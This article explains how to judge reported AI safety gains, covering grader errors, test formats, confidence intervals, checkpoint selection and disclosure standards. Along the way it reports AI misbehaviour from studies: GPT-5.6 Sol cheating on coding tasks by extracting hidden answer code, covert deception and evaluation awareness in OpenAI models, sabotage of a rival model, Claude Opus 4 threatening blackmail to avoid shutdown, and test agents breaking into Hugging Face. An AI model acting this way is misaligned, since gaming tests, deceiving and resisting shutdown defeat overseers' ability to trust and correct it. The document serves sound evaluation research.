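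Testing two versions of a model with different numbers of tries per request can create an apparent safety gain. A model that responds harmfully on 5% of tries will score 5% if each request gets one try, and about 40% if each gets ten and any harmful response counts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A developer that gave the old version ten tries and the new version one could report a fall from 40% to 5% without changing the model.

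Test items can be unsuitable too. Another study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and the models complied with 31% to 52% of them even without provocation. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of the developer's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. A model that refuses more of these requests gets a better safety score, but it may only have become less useful.

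Graders make two kinds of error, missing harmful responses and raising false alarms about harmless ones. For one try per request, the expected result is

measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both respond harmfully 50% of the time. The grader is right about 80% of each system's responses, yet the measured rates of harmful responses are 60% and 46%. This happens if the grader catches 90% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second. If the second system replaced the first, its developer would report a 14-point gain that came entirely from the grader's errors. They also cite a real case in which graders often mistook one model's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely made that mistake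 with other models. Safety training can change the style of a model's responses, so a grader that was accurate before the training needs to be checked again afterwards.

A grader with constant error rates can make a real gain look smaller. Suppose the true rate of harmful responses falls from 10% to 5%, and the grader detects 90% of harmful responses with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The measured rate falls from 13.5% to 9.3%, so a 50% reduction looks like 31%. A reader who knows the grader's error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured rate and dividing by the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates. For the measured 13.5%, (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives the true 10%.

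### Question format and scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much test conditions matter for six leading models, all in versions from February 2026. The main experiment had 60,112 scored responses and a preregistered plan. It covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses) and whether models refuse the right requests. A smaller experiment gave five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form:

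| Test | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

A program read off the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so the differences reflect both the format and the grader. They are still large enough to change a ranking. On sycophancy, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but lost 60.0% to 75.0% in open-ended form.

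The main experiment also compared plain models with models run in a scaffold, which is software that may give a model tools, prompt it to criticise its own answer or split its task into parts. Across all the tests, an average of 75.9% of the plain models' responses were safe. Two scaffolds changed this by less than a percentage point, but the one that split up tasks lowered it to 68.6%. That scaffold usually left the multiple-choice options out of the parts it passed on. When Gringras restored the options in a smaller trial with five models, four recovered between 40% and 91% of the drop in their safety scores, and the fifth recovered none. Much of the apparent loss of safety was therefore due to the missing options.

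Opposite changes also largely cancelled out in averages. On sycophancy, splitting up the task lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8, but the average over five models changed by only 0.4. A developer's average across models or tests may therefore be a poor guide to the product a customer will use.

The way a study scores unreadable answers can change the direction of its result. When Gringras counted such answers as unsafe, one scaffold lowered Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice score by 1.6 points, but when they were excluded, it raised the score by 0.6. Grading refusals by keywords instead of with a language model would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras also discovered that the items first registered as a sycophancy test measured factual knowledge about AI. Reading the raw responses exposed a software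 bug that had produced a false 48-point gap, which is a good reason to ask for a sample of the raw responses.

Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, to build most of the testing software. Excluding that model reduced the effect of splitting up tasks from 7.3 points to 5.6. The experiments did not include tests for deception or dangerous capabilities, which may be more or less sensitive to format.

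### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, the research group METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got results that differed more than twentyfold depending on one scoring rule. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a person needs to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can run for two hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

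A time horizon measures capability, so a longer one is not a safety gain. Evaluators use it to judge risk because a model that can complete long tasks on its own could do more damage or take over more of the work of AI research. In an earlier report, METR cited a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, when it judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

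METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
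| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

For example, a model might make 20 attempts at long tasks, solving six honestly, failing eight and cheating on six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure (6/20), 43% if METR discards those attempts (6/14), and 60% if cheating counts as success (12/20). The time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to the success rates crosses 50%. If the model still succeeds on more than half of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond them, where METR has no data.

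Counting cheating as failure also assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, while counting it as success treats an exploit as equal to a solution. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which made the interval very wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the 11.3 hours.

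METR found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. A reported drop in deception could likewise mean that a model deceives less or that it hides its deception better.

### The anti-scheming study

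OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to reduce scheming in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, through training. Scheming means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Models at the time rarely had the opportunity or the consistent goals to scheme, so the researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

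Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo explains the procedure in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025). Some training exercises gave the model a task it could complete only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to decline openly. Others had a conflict that the model could resolve honestly, so that it would not learn to refuse everything. The researchers first ran the models with written principles in view, such as taking no covert actions. They kept the runs in which a model behaved well and its reasoning cited the principles, then trained the models to reproduce those runs without seeing the principles. In a second stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward good actions, regardless of the reasoning.

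The main test had 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios, which different researchers built separately from the training exercises. OpenAI also ran its own Chat Deception test, based on conversations representative of real use.

| Test | Before training | After training | Difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 evaluations, o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 12.6 points | 97% |
| 26 evaluations, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 8.4 points | 97% |
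| Chat Deception | 31.4% | 14.2% | 17.2 points | 55% |

OpenAI describes the first two results as roughly a 30-fold reduction. On Chat Deception, the rate fell by more percentage points but only 2.2-fold, and about one conversation in seven still involved deception. OpenAI cautions that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison and says it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller. The smaller reduction is probably more relevant to how the training would affect ordinary users.

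In the 26 evaluations, staff read the model's written reasoning in every flagged case and counted only those in which it clearly intended to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser rule would roughly double every rate, leaving the relative reduction unchanged. Under the strict rule, a model that stopped writing down its intentions could seem to improve without behaving any better. But even the looser rule would put o3 at only about 0.8% after training, so missing written intentions probably explain little of the fall.

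The study's baseline is a strength because the researchers compared each model with itself before the extra training, which rules out a switch to a newer model as the source of the gain. OpenAI did most of the training and Apollo led the evaluations, but they published the study jointly and shared their training and test data. The study is therefore not independent evidence, though it is better than a developer's test of its own work.

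### Evaluation awareness in the study

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. A model could score well on the 26 evaluations by learning never to deceive, which would help users, but it could also score well by learning to behave honestly whenever a situation looks like a test for deception, which would not help them.

Hobbhahn's team counted awareness only when a model's reasoning contained a clear statement that someone was testing its honesty or alignment. In o3, such statements rose from roughly 2% of runs before the training to about 5% afterwards. Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in all of those runs, they would account for only about 5 points of the 12.6-point reduction. Explicit awareness therefore can't explain most of the reduction, and Hobbhahn thinks awareness is very unlikely to explain all of it.

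The researchers then edited the models' reasoning to find out whether awareness changed behaviour. Removing thoughts about being tested from runs that contained them raised the rate of covert actions from about 13% to 24%. Inserting such thoughts into other runs lowered it from about 24% to 18%. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. They also show that awareness is only one influence, since about 18% of the runs with inserted thoughts still ended in covert action.

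These measures miss awareness that a model doesn't put into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified it as a test 12.5% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet Opus 4.5 mentioned a test unprompted in 11.0% of interactions, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. A reader who saw only the second pair of figures would conclude that awareness had almost disappeared.

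Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. The same paper cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which artificially raising or lowering awareness changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions, depending on the model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Developers who report low evaluation awareness should therefore explain how they looked for it.

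OpenAI and Apollo don't claim to have eliminated scheming. OpenAI warns that greater awareness may have contributed to the results and that the analysis depends on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. Hobbhahn adds that the team tested an easy case, because nobody had instructed or trained the models to resist the anti-scheming training. He calls the result a small step and says it is unclear whether it would carry over to future models with more consistent goals.

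In the remaining failures, the model sometimes ignored the principles, cited them and deceived anyway, or invented one that permitted lying. In another experiment, the team trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage a rival model. Anti-scheming training made this much rarer, but according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, adversarial prompts could bring it back. Further training on coding, with over 100 times the computing power of the anti-scheming training, raised the rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%. Compared with o4-mini's original rate of 8.7%, that would be an 11-fold reduction instead of a 29-fold one. A gain measured just after safety training may therefore be larger than the gain in a later product.

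### Training on material close to the test

A model can also improve on a test because its training included the test items or close variants of them. In the earlier example, failures fell from 10% to 5% after a revision. That drop could occur without any improvement in new situations if half of the test items resembled the training material, and the model stopped failing on those but still failed on 10% of the rest.

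The remedy is to report results on held-out items, which are absent from the training material and differ from it in more than wording. The anti-scheming study did this well. Covert actions fell to almost zero in the training exercises and to 0.3–0.4% in evaluations of other kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage and deliberate underperformance. But held-out items can still look like artificial tests, so they don't remove the problem of evaluation awareness.

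Most readers can't check whether a model's training data overlaps with its test data, because they don't know what the training included. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of company transparency in which no major developer adequately disclosed this overlap. If a report doesn't mention overlap, the reader should treat it as unknown and give more weight to tests that someone outside the company wrote after training ended.

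### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety scores rise because a model is better at most things. A more knowledgeable model will do better on a truthfulness test made of factual questions, even if nobody has worked on its honesty. In 2024, Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting such general improvements as progress on safety. Across dozens of models, they found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. Gringras (2026) cites the same kind of correlation as a reason to ask what safety benchmarks measure.

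Later work suggests another way capability could raise a safety score. Hobbhahn compared early and late versions of an internal OpenAI model that underwent long reinforcement learning with no safety training. Explicit evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 54% on the same strict measure, and Hobbhahn said he could no longer trust its scores. If aware models behave better in tests, a capable model may look more honest without treating users any differently. Capability doesn't improve every score, though, as GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate of cheating shows.

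A reader can roughly correct for general capability if scores for enough earlier models are available. Suppose each 10 points on general capability tests went with 4 extra points on a safety test. If a new model gains 10 points in capability and 5 in safety, only one of those 5 points exceeds the trend. The other four may still benefit users, but the developer can't credit them to its safety work. With only a few earlier models, or several from the same family, the trend is too uncertain for this correction. Comparing a model with and without the safety training, as OpenAI and Apollo did, is better.

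### What a safety test can establish

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the criticisms of attack success rates but argues that a test can support specific claims, and that a developer can calculate in advance which ones. She disagrees with readers who conclude from such problems that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless.

Suppose a model responds harmfully to either 1% or 0.5% of requests, and a test of 520 requests finds no harmful responses. The chance of this result is 0.99⁵²⁰, or 0.5%, at the higher rate and 0.995⁵²⁰, or 7.4%, at the lower rate. The result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is good evidence for that rate. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate and hardly helps to choose between them.

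| Rates to tell apart | Requests needed for a clean result to be 10 times as likely at the lower rate |
|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 4,600 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | about 460,000 |

Testing a model on hundreds of requests is affordable, but testing it on hundreds of thousands may be too expensive, particularly if people have to grade the responses. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones, so developers need other kinds of evidence for those.

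One harmful response can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean result (no harmful responses), depending on how common the harm is. If a model is tested on 520 requests and its rate of harmful responses is either 0.01% or 0.005%, a clean result is only 1.03 times as likely at the lower rate, while a single harmful response is 1.9 times as likely at the higher rate. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a single harmful response favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five on average and the lower rate fewer than three.

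Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. If a procedure provokes harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attempt is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one (0.90 / 0.10). If it works on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failed attempt is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model (0.15 / 0.10). The attack success rate on unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone does not show the difference.

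Kaur's calculations assume that the requests represent real use, that good behaviour on them extends to other situations, and that the responses are roughly independent. Evaluation awareness can break the last assumption, because a model that recognises the test may behave well throughout. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of doing this, it would produce a clean result at least 20% of the time. A clean result could then favour safety by at most five to one, however many requests the test included.

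## Calculate the uncertainty of a reported AI safety gain

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 500 harmful requests before extra safety training and 500 after. The old version fails on 40 (8%) and the new one on 25 (5%), so the developer reports a gain of three percentage points. Even if the test measures the right thing, some or all of that gain may be due to chance. How much could be chance depends on details the two percentages leave out, such as whether both versions answered the same prompts and how many versions the developer tried.

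### Two independent samples

If each version had answered its own random set of 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

= √(0.08 × 0.92/500 + 0.05 × 0.95/500) = 1.56 percentage points

The 95% interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 1.56, or −0.05 to 6.05 points. It just includes zero, so the gain is not statistically significant.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains this calculation by treating the prompts as a random draw from a much larger set of possible prompts. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* made a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. If each chatbot always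 gave the same answer when sent the same prompt, 8% and 5% would be their exact failure rates on these 500 prompts. The interval is for generalized accuracy, which matters more to users because they will send other prompts. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### The same prompts for both versions

Developers usually give both versions the same prompts, which allows a paired comparison. Suppose the results were:

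| | Passes after training | Fails after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed before | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Passed before | 450 | 10 | 460 |
| Total | 475 | 25 | 500 |

The training fixed 25 failures and introduced 10 new ones. If b is the number fixed and c the number of new failures, then

SE = √([(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n)

= √([35/500 − 0.03²] / 500) = 1.18 percentage points

The interval is now 0.7 to 5.3 points, which excludes zero. It is narrower because both versions get the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for both versions, and with separate samples, one version might get more of them by chance.

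Miller gives an equivalent formula that uses the standard error of each version's score and the correlation r between their scores:

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

In this example r is 0.44. Miller recommends publishing the correlation and the paired standard error, because a reader can't work them out from the two failure rates. Several patterns of fixed and new failures would produce the same fall from 8% to 5%:

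| Failures fixed | New failures | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 1.5 to 4.5 points |
| 25 | 10 | 0.7 to 5.3 points |
| 38 | 23 | −0.05 to 6.05 points |

The last row is what we would expect if the two versions' failures were independent, in which case pairing makes no difference.

Comparing separate intervals for the two versions can hide a real gain. Here the intervals are 5.6% to 10.4% and 3.1% to 6.9%, which overlap even though the paired interval excludes zero. Intervals that don't overlap are much stronger evidence. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which tests defences against harmful multi-turn conversations, gives an interval for every score. On the model Qwen3-8B, the interval for one of its methods didn't overlap with that of the strongest competing method on any of the five sets of conversations. Other differences in the paper were less clear.

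Detecting a reduction in rare failures requires far more prompts. Kaur calculates that an unpaired, one-sided test (one that tests only for an improvement) with 520 prompts per version has only about a 23% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. For an 80% chance, each version would need about 3,680 prompts.

### Prompts that share a template

The calculations so far assume that each prompt provides separate evidence. Test designers often write a few templates and vary the details, and a model that fails on one variant will probably fail on others. If the 500 prompts are 50 templates with 10 variants each, and results within a template have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the variance of the average grows by the design effect:

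1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

Here m is the number of variants per template. Multiplying the unpaired standard error by √3.7 raises it from 1.56 to 2.99 points and widens the interval to between −2.9 and 8.9. The 500 prompts contain about as much information as 135 independent ones. The same correction reduced eight papers from one research group to the equivalent of one or two independent papers.

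A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some tests. Miller examined MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and found that grouping the translations of each question made the standard error 1.9 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. The standard error tripled for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but rose by only 10% for another reading test. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on long software tasks, and its main comparison uses 55 runs per model in 11 simulated environments. Treating those runs as independent would make the intervals about half as wide as they should be. All of these tests measure capability, and the correlation in a safety test could be higher or lower.

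When two versions of a model answer the same templated prompts, the uncertainty of the gain depends on both pairing and grouping. The relevant correlation is then between changes in the results for variants of the same template, such as whether the training fixes several of them together. If that correlation were also 0.3, the paired interval would run from −1.4 to 7.4 points. The gain would be statistically significant only if the correlation were below about 0.08.

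Someone with the results for each prompt can avoid assuming a correlation by using the cluster-robust standard error, with templates in place of research groups. Each prompt scores 1 if the training fixed it, −1 if it newly failed and 0 otherwise. The analyst subtracts the average change from every score, adds up the results within each template, and then squares and adds the template totals:

SE = (1/n) × √(sum of the squared template totals)

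### Repeated answers, training runs and graders

A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Miller separates this variation from the differences between prompts:

variance of the average score = (variance between prompts + variance between answers / K) / n

In Miller's example, the prompts' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Raising K, the number of answers per prompt, from one to two reduces the variance by a third, and raising it from one to four reduces the variance by half. Even unlimited answers can't reduce the variance by more than two thirds, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. The analyst should average the answers to each prompt before calculating the uncertainty, because four answers to each of 500 prompts are not 2,000 independent results.

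The test determines whether it helps more to collect extra answers to each question or to add questions. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On one task, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but their success varied more between questions than on the other task, so adding questions would be more useful there and collecting extra answers less so.

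A report also needs to state whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found harmful responses to four of the prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with harmful responses is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the share of those that were harmful because the report doesn't give the number.

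Some developers remove the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely word each time. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce the standard error, since it changes the behaviour under test. A chatbot that complies with a harmful request on 30% of tries at its normal setting might never comply at temperature zero.

A standard error based on the spread of scores across prompts normally covers both the choice of prompts and the randomness of answers. It doesn't cover differences between training runs. Repeating the safety training with a different random starting point would produce a slightly different model. This variation matters for a claim that the training method works, but not for a claim about one finished model. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of one point, the paired standard error rises from 1.18 to √(1.18² + 1²)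 = 1.55 points, and the interval becomes −0.03 to 6.03.

Developers can measure this variation by repeating the training, but a few runs give only a rough estimate. If three runs produced gains of 2, 3 and 4 points, the average would be 3 with a standard error of 0.58. With only three results, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the average instead of 1.96, so the interval for the average gain across further runs on the same prompts is 0.5 to 5.5 points.

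A grader's random mistakes add to the spread of scores, so they widen the error bars. But if the grader consistently misjudges one version's style, the estimate and its error bars shift together, and the error bars don't account for the bias. Reporting the gain under two different graders would help expose this bias.

Some recent papers state what their intervals omit. The intervals in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cover variation between prompts but not grader noise or variation between training runs. For scores based on the worst of several answers, they also omit the variation from drawing a new set of answers. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) generates answers with three random seeds, calculates a confidence interval by resampling the prompts, and reports the variation between seeds separately.

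### No failures in 300 trials

The ordinary formula breaks down if a model never fails, because p(1 − p)/n is then zero and the interval has no width. A better approach is to find the failure rate at which a clean result would be unlikely. With 300 independent trials,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

If a model passes all 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, because a model with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't rule out a rate just below 1%, which would produce nearly 10,000 failures in a million similar requests.

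The bound is much weaker when trials are related. If the 300 prompts are ten variants each of 30 templates, and the variants of a template always succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is 9.5%. Kaur adds that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has made only one independent attempt.

Repeating a single task gives little assurance unless the number of runs is large. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes an AI agent that caused no damage in eight runs of a task, but the two-sided 95% interval for its damage rate still extended to 36.9%. The same model caused damage in four of 16 runs of another task. At that rate, a single run would show no damage 75% of the time, and all eight runs in a set of eight would show no damage 10% of the time.

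The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. A model might fail on a kind of request that customers send often but the test hardly includes, and the test wouldn't reveal this however many clean results it produced. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The harmful prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. They therefore don't represent ordinary use, though they may still resemble what attackers send.

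### A biology trial with 153 novices

A trial that finds no significant difference can be as easy to misread as a test with no failures. Some safety claims concern what people can do with an AI model's help, and researchers test these by randomly giving some participants access to one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026), 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. The primary outcome was completing the core series, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

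The difference of −1.4 points has an approximate 95% interval of −8.8 to 6.1, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate or greatly reduced it. The result would therefore be weak evidence for a developer's claim that AI doesn't help novices. If AI did double the rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have only about a 28% chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 320 people in each group.

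Hong and colleagues also did a post hoc analysis that combined the results from individual tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate points in the opposite direction from the primary outcome, but it is also inconclusive, because the interval runs from a success rate 26% lower with AI to one 162% higher. A post hoc analysis is better suited to suggesting what to test next than to establishing a benefit. The trial as a whole shows neither that AI helped nor that it made no difference.

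Researchers can show that an effect, such as the gap between preprint and published trials, is negligible only if its uncertainty interval lies entirely within limits set in advance. Gringras set the limits for a scaffold's average effect at two percentage points either way, and the estimates for two scaffolds were precise enough to meet them. That study had tens of thousands of responses, whereas only nine people in the biology trial achieved the primary outcome.

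A larger human trial could still give a misleading result if participants in the comparison group secretly used AI or the model changed during the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends checking for unauthorised AI use and keeping the model version fixed.

### The best of ten candidates

None of the intervals above accounts for a developer choosing its best result. Developers save many versions of a model during training (checkpoints) and may also try several system prompts and safety metrics. Luck inflates the best result, as it did for the company that reported only its best comparison. On average, the best of ten equally good candidates with independent results looks about 1.5 standard errors better than it is.

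In the chatbot example, suppose the extra training achieved nothing and ten checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 8%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 1.21 points, so the lowest of the ten would be about 1.9 points below the true rate on average. When all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, they share part of their error, and that part can't affect which checkpoint has the lowest measured rate. If their scores have the correlation of 0.44 found earlier, the standard error that matters for the choice is 1.21 × √(1 − 0.44), or 0.91 points.

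| Equally good candidates | Average advantage of the best | Apparent gain over the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.3 points |

Choosing the best of ten checkpoints that made no real improvement would therefore produce nearly half of the reported three-point gain. Ten checkpoints, five system prompts and two metrics make 100 combinations, but many would give similar results, so the inflation would be smaller than in the last row.

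*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured how well a pattern in a model's internal activity separates contrasting prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones. It chose the pattern that best separated 16 pairs of prompts and then measured the separation on the same 16 pairs, which is a clear example of selection. For one small Llama model, the reported score was 8.37, above the 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95 from resampling the pairs.

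A held-out test removes this bias. The developer chooses a checkpoint using the first 500 prompts, then runs it and the old version on 500 new ones. The luck that helped the checkpoint get chosen doesn't carry over to the new prompts, so a checkpoint that is no better than the old version will fail on about 8% of them, while a better one should keep its advantage. All the variants of a template must be in the same set, or the second test will partly repeat the first. The developer also has to accept the second result, because trying another checkpoint whenever the result is disappointing makes the new prompts part of the selection.

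Splitting the original 500 prompts in half would avoid writing new ones but make the estimate less precise. With 250 held-out prompts and the same proportions of fixed and new failures, the paired interval would be −0.3 to 6.3 points instead of 0.7 to 5.3.

### How often reports include uncertainty

Published safety results often lack the figures needed for these calculations. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 94% acknowledged uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer, but that the benchmarks typically gave single figures without confidence intervals. The paper doesn't report the exact share that gave an interval, and it describes its counts as indicative.

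*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), a review of AI hiring tools, found that 21 of 28 reports of results (75%) gave no measure of variability. Kaur's preliminary check of nine developer documents found only one result with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Without those two numbers, a reader can't calculate even the simplest interval for a failure rate. None of the nine documents described how closely related the trials were.

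In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests, for public comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose tests, run them, and analyse and report the results. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, has a built-in function for calculating the standard error of an average score. But a function that treats every prompt as independent won't correct for shared templates unless the evaluator specifies the groups.

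*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators list the sources of uncertainty they considered and those they left out, including sampling, graders and differences between models. It also proposes that they report whether they used paired comparisons or accounted for groups and repeated runs. The chatbot's developer could do most of this in a few lines by stating the 25 fixed and 10 new failures, the 50 templates, the number of answers per prompt and the number of checkpoints it tried.

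## Ask for disclosure and outside checks before peer review

Even if a developer publishes the counts, templates and checkpoints behind a safety gain, readers have to trust that the list is complete. Peer review can't confirm that, and it often comes too late. COVID-19 trials typically took about six months to get from preprint to journal. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by the end of September OpenAI had released a newer model, Astra. Medicine has safeguards that work before publication, and most can be adapted to AI safety gains.

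### Five standards from medicine

A developer could register a safety test as investigators register a clinical trial, by publishing the test items, grader, number of tries per request and planned comparison before testing a model. Because developers replace models within months, registering one protocol for a whole series makes more sense than registering a new plan for each model. If the developer later changes the test, it can run the same model on both versions to show how much of the next gain in scores comes from the change. OpenAI recommends that reports state which claim a test was designed to check.

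Registration suits measurement better than the search for new failures, because testers in such a search have to adapt as they go. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail a fictional user who planned to shut it down. The researchers had set out to provoke this and closed off other options until the model tried blackmail. The UK AI Security Institute has criticised many scheming tests for lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Aengus Lynch, the blackmail study's lead author, defended the approach as a way to show people what the risks look like. Such a search can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

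Testing a new version of a model on scenarios chosen because the old version failed them can also create a false safety gain. Suppose each version fails at random on 10% of 1,000 scenarios, and testers keep the 100 on which the old version failed. The old version's recorded failure rate on those scenarios is 100%, and the new version's will be about 10%. Running the old version on them again corrects for chance, but the comparison will still favour the new version if the scenarios exploit weaknesses particular to the old one. Testers should therefore search for failures in the new version as hard as they did in the old.

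The second standard is to report every test. A developer can automatically test hundreds of saved versions, too many to write up, so the testing software could log the date, model version, test and score of every run, and an outsider could hold a copy from the start. The log should include versions used only internally. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

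Access to data and materials needs more adaptation because patient records stay informative after publication, but a test item can end up in a later model's training data. A developer could publish some of the items and leave the rest with an outside organisation. If the two sets were initially equally difficult, and a later model fails on 2% of the published items but 6% of the secret ones, it has probably learned the published ones. Some materials, such as detailed questions about making a pathogen, are too dangerous to publish, so outsiders have to inspect them in confidence.

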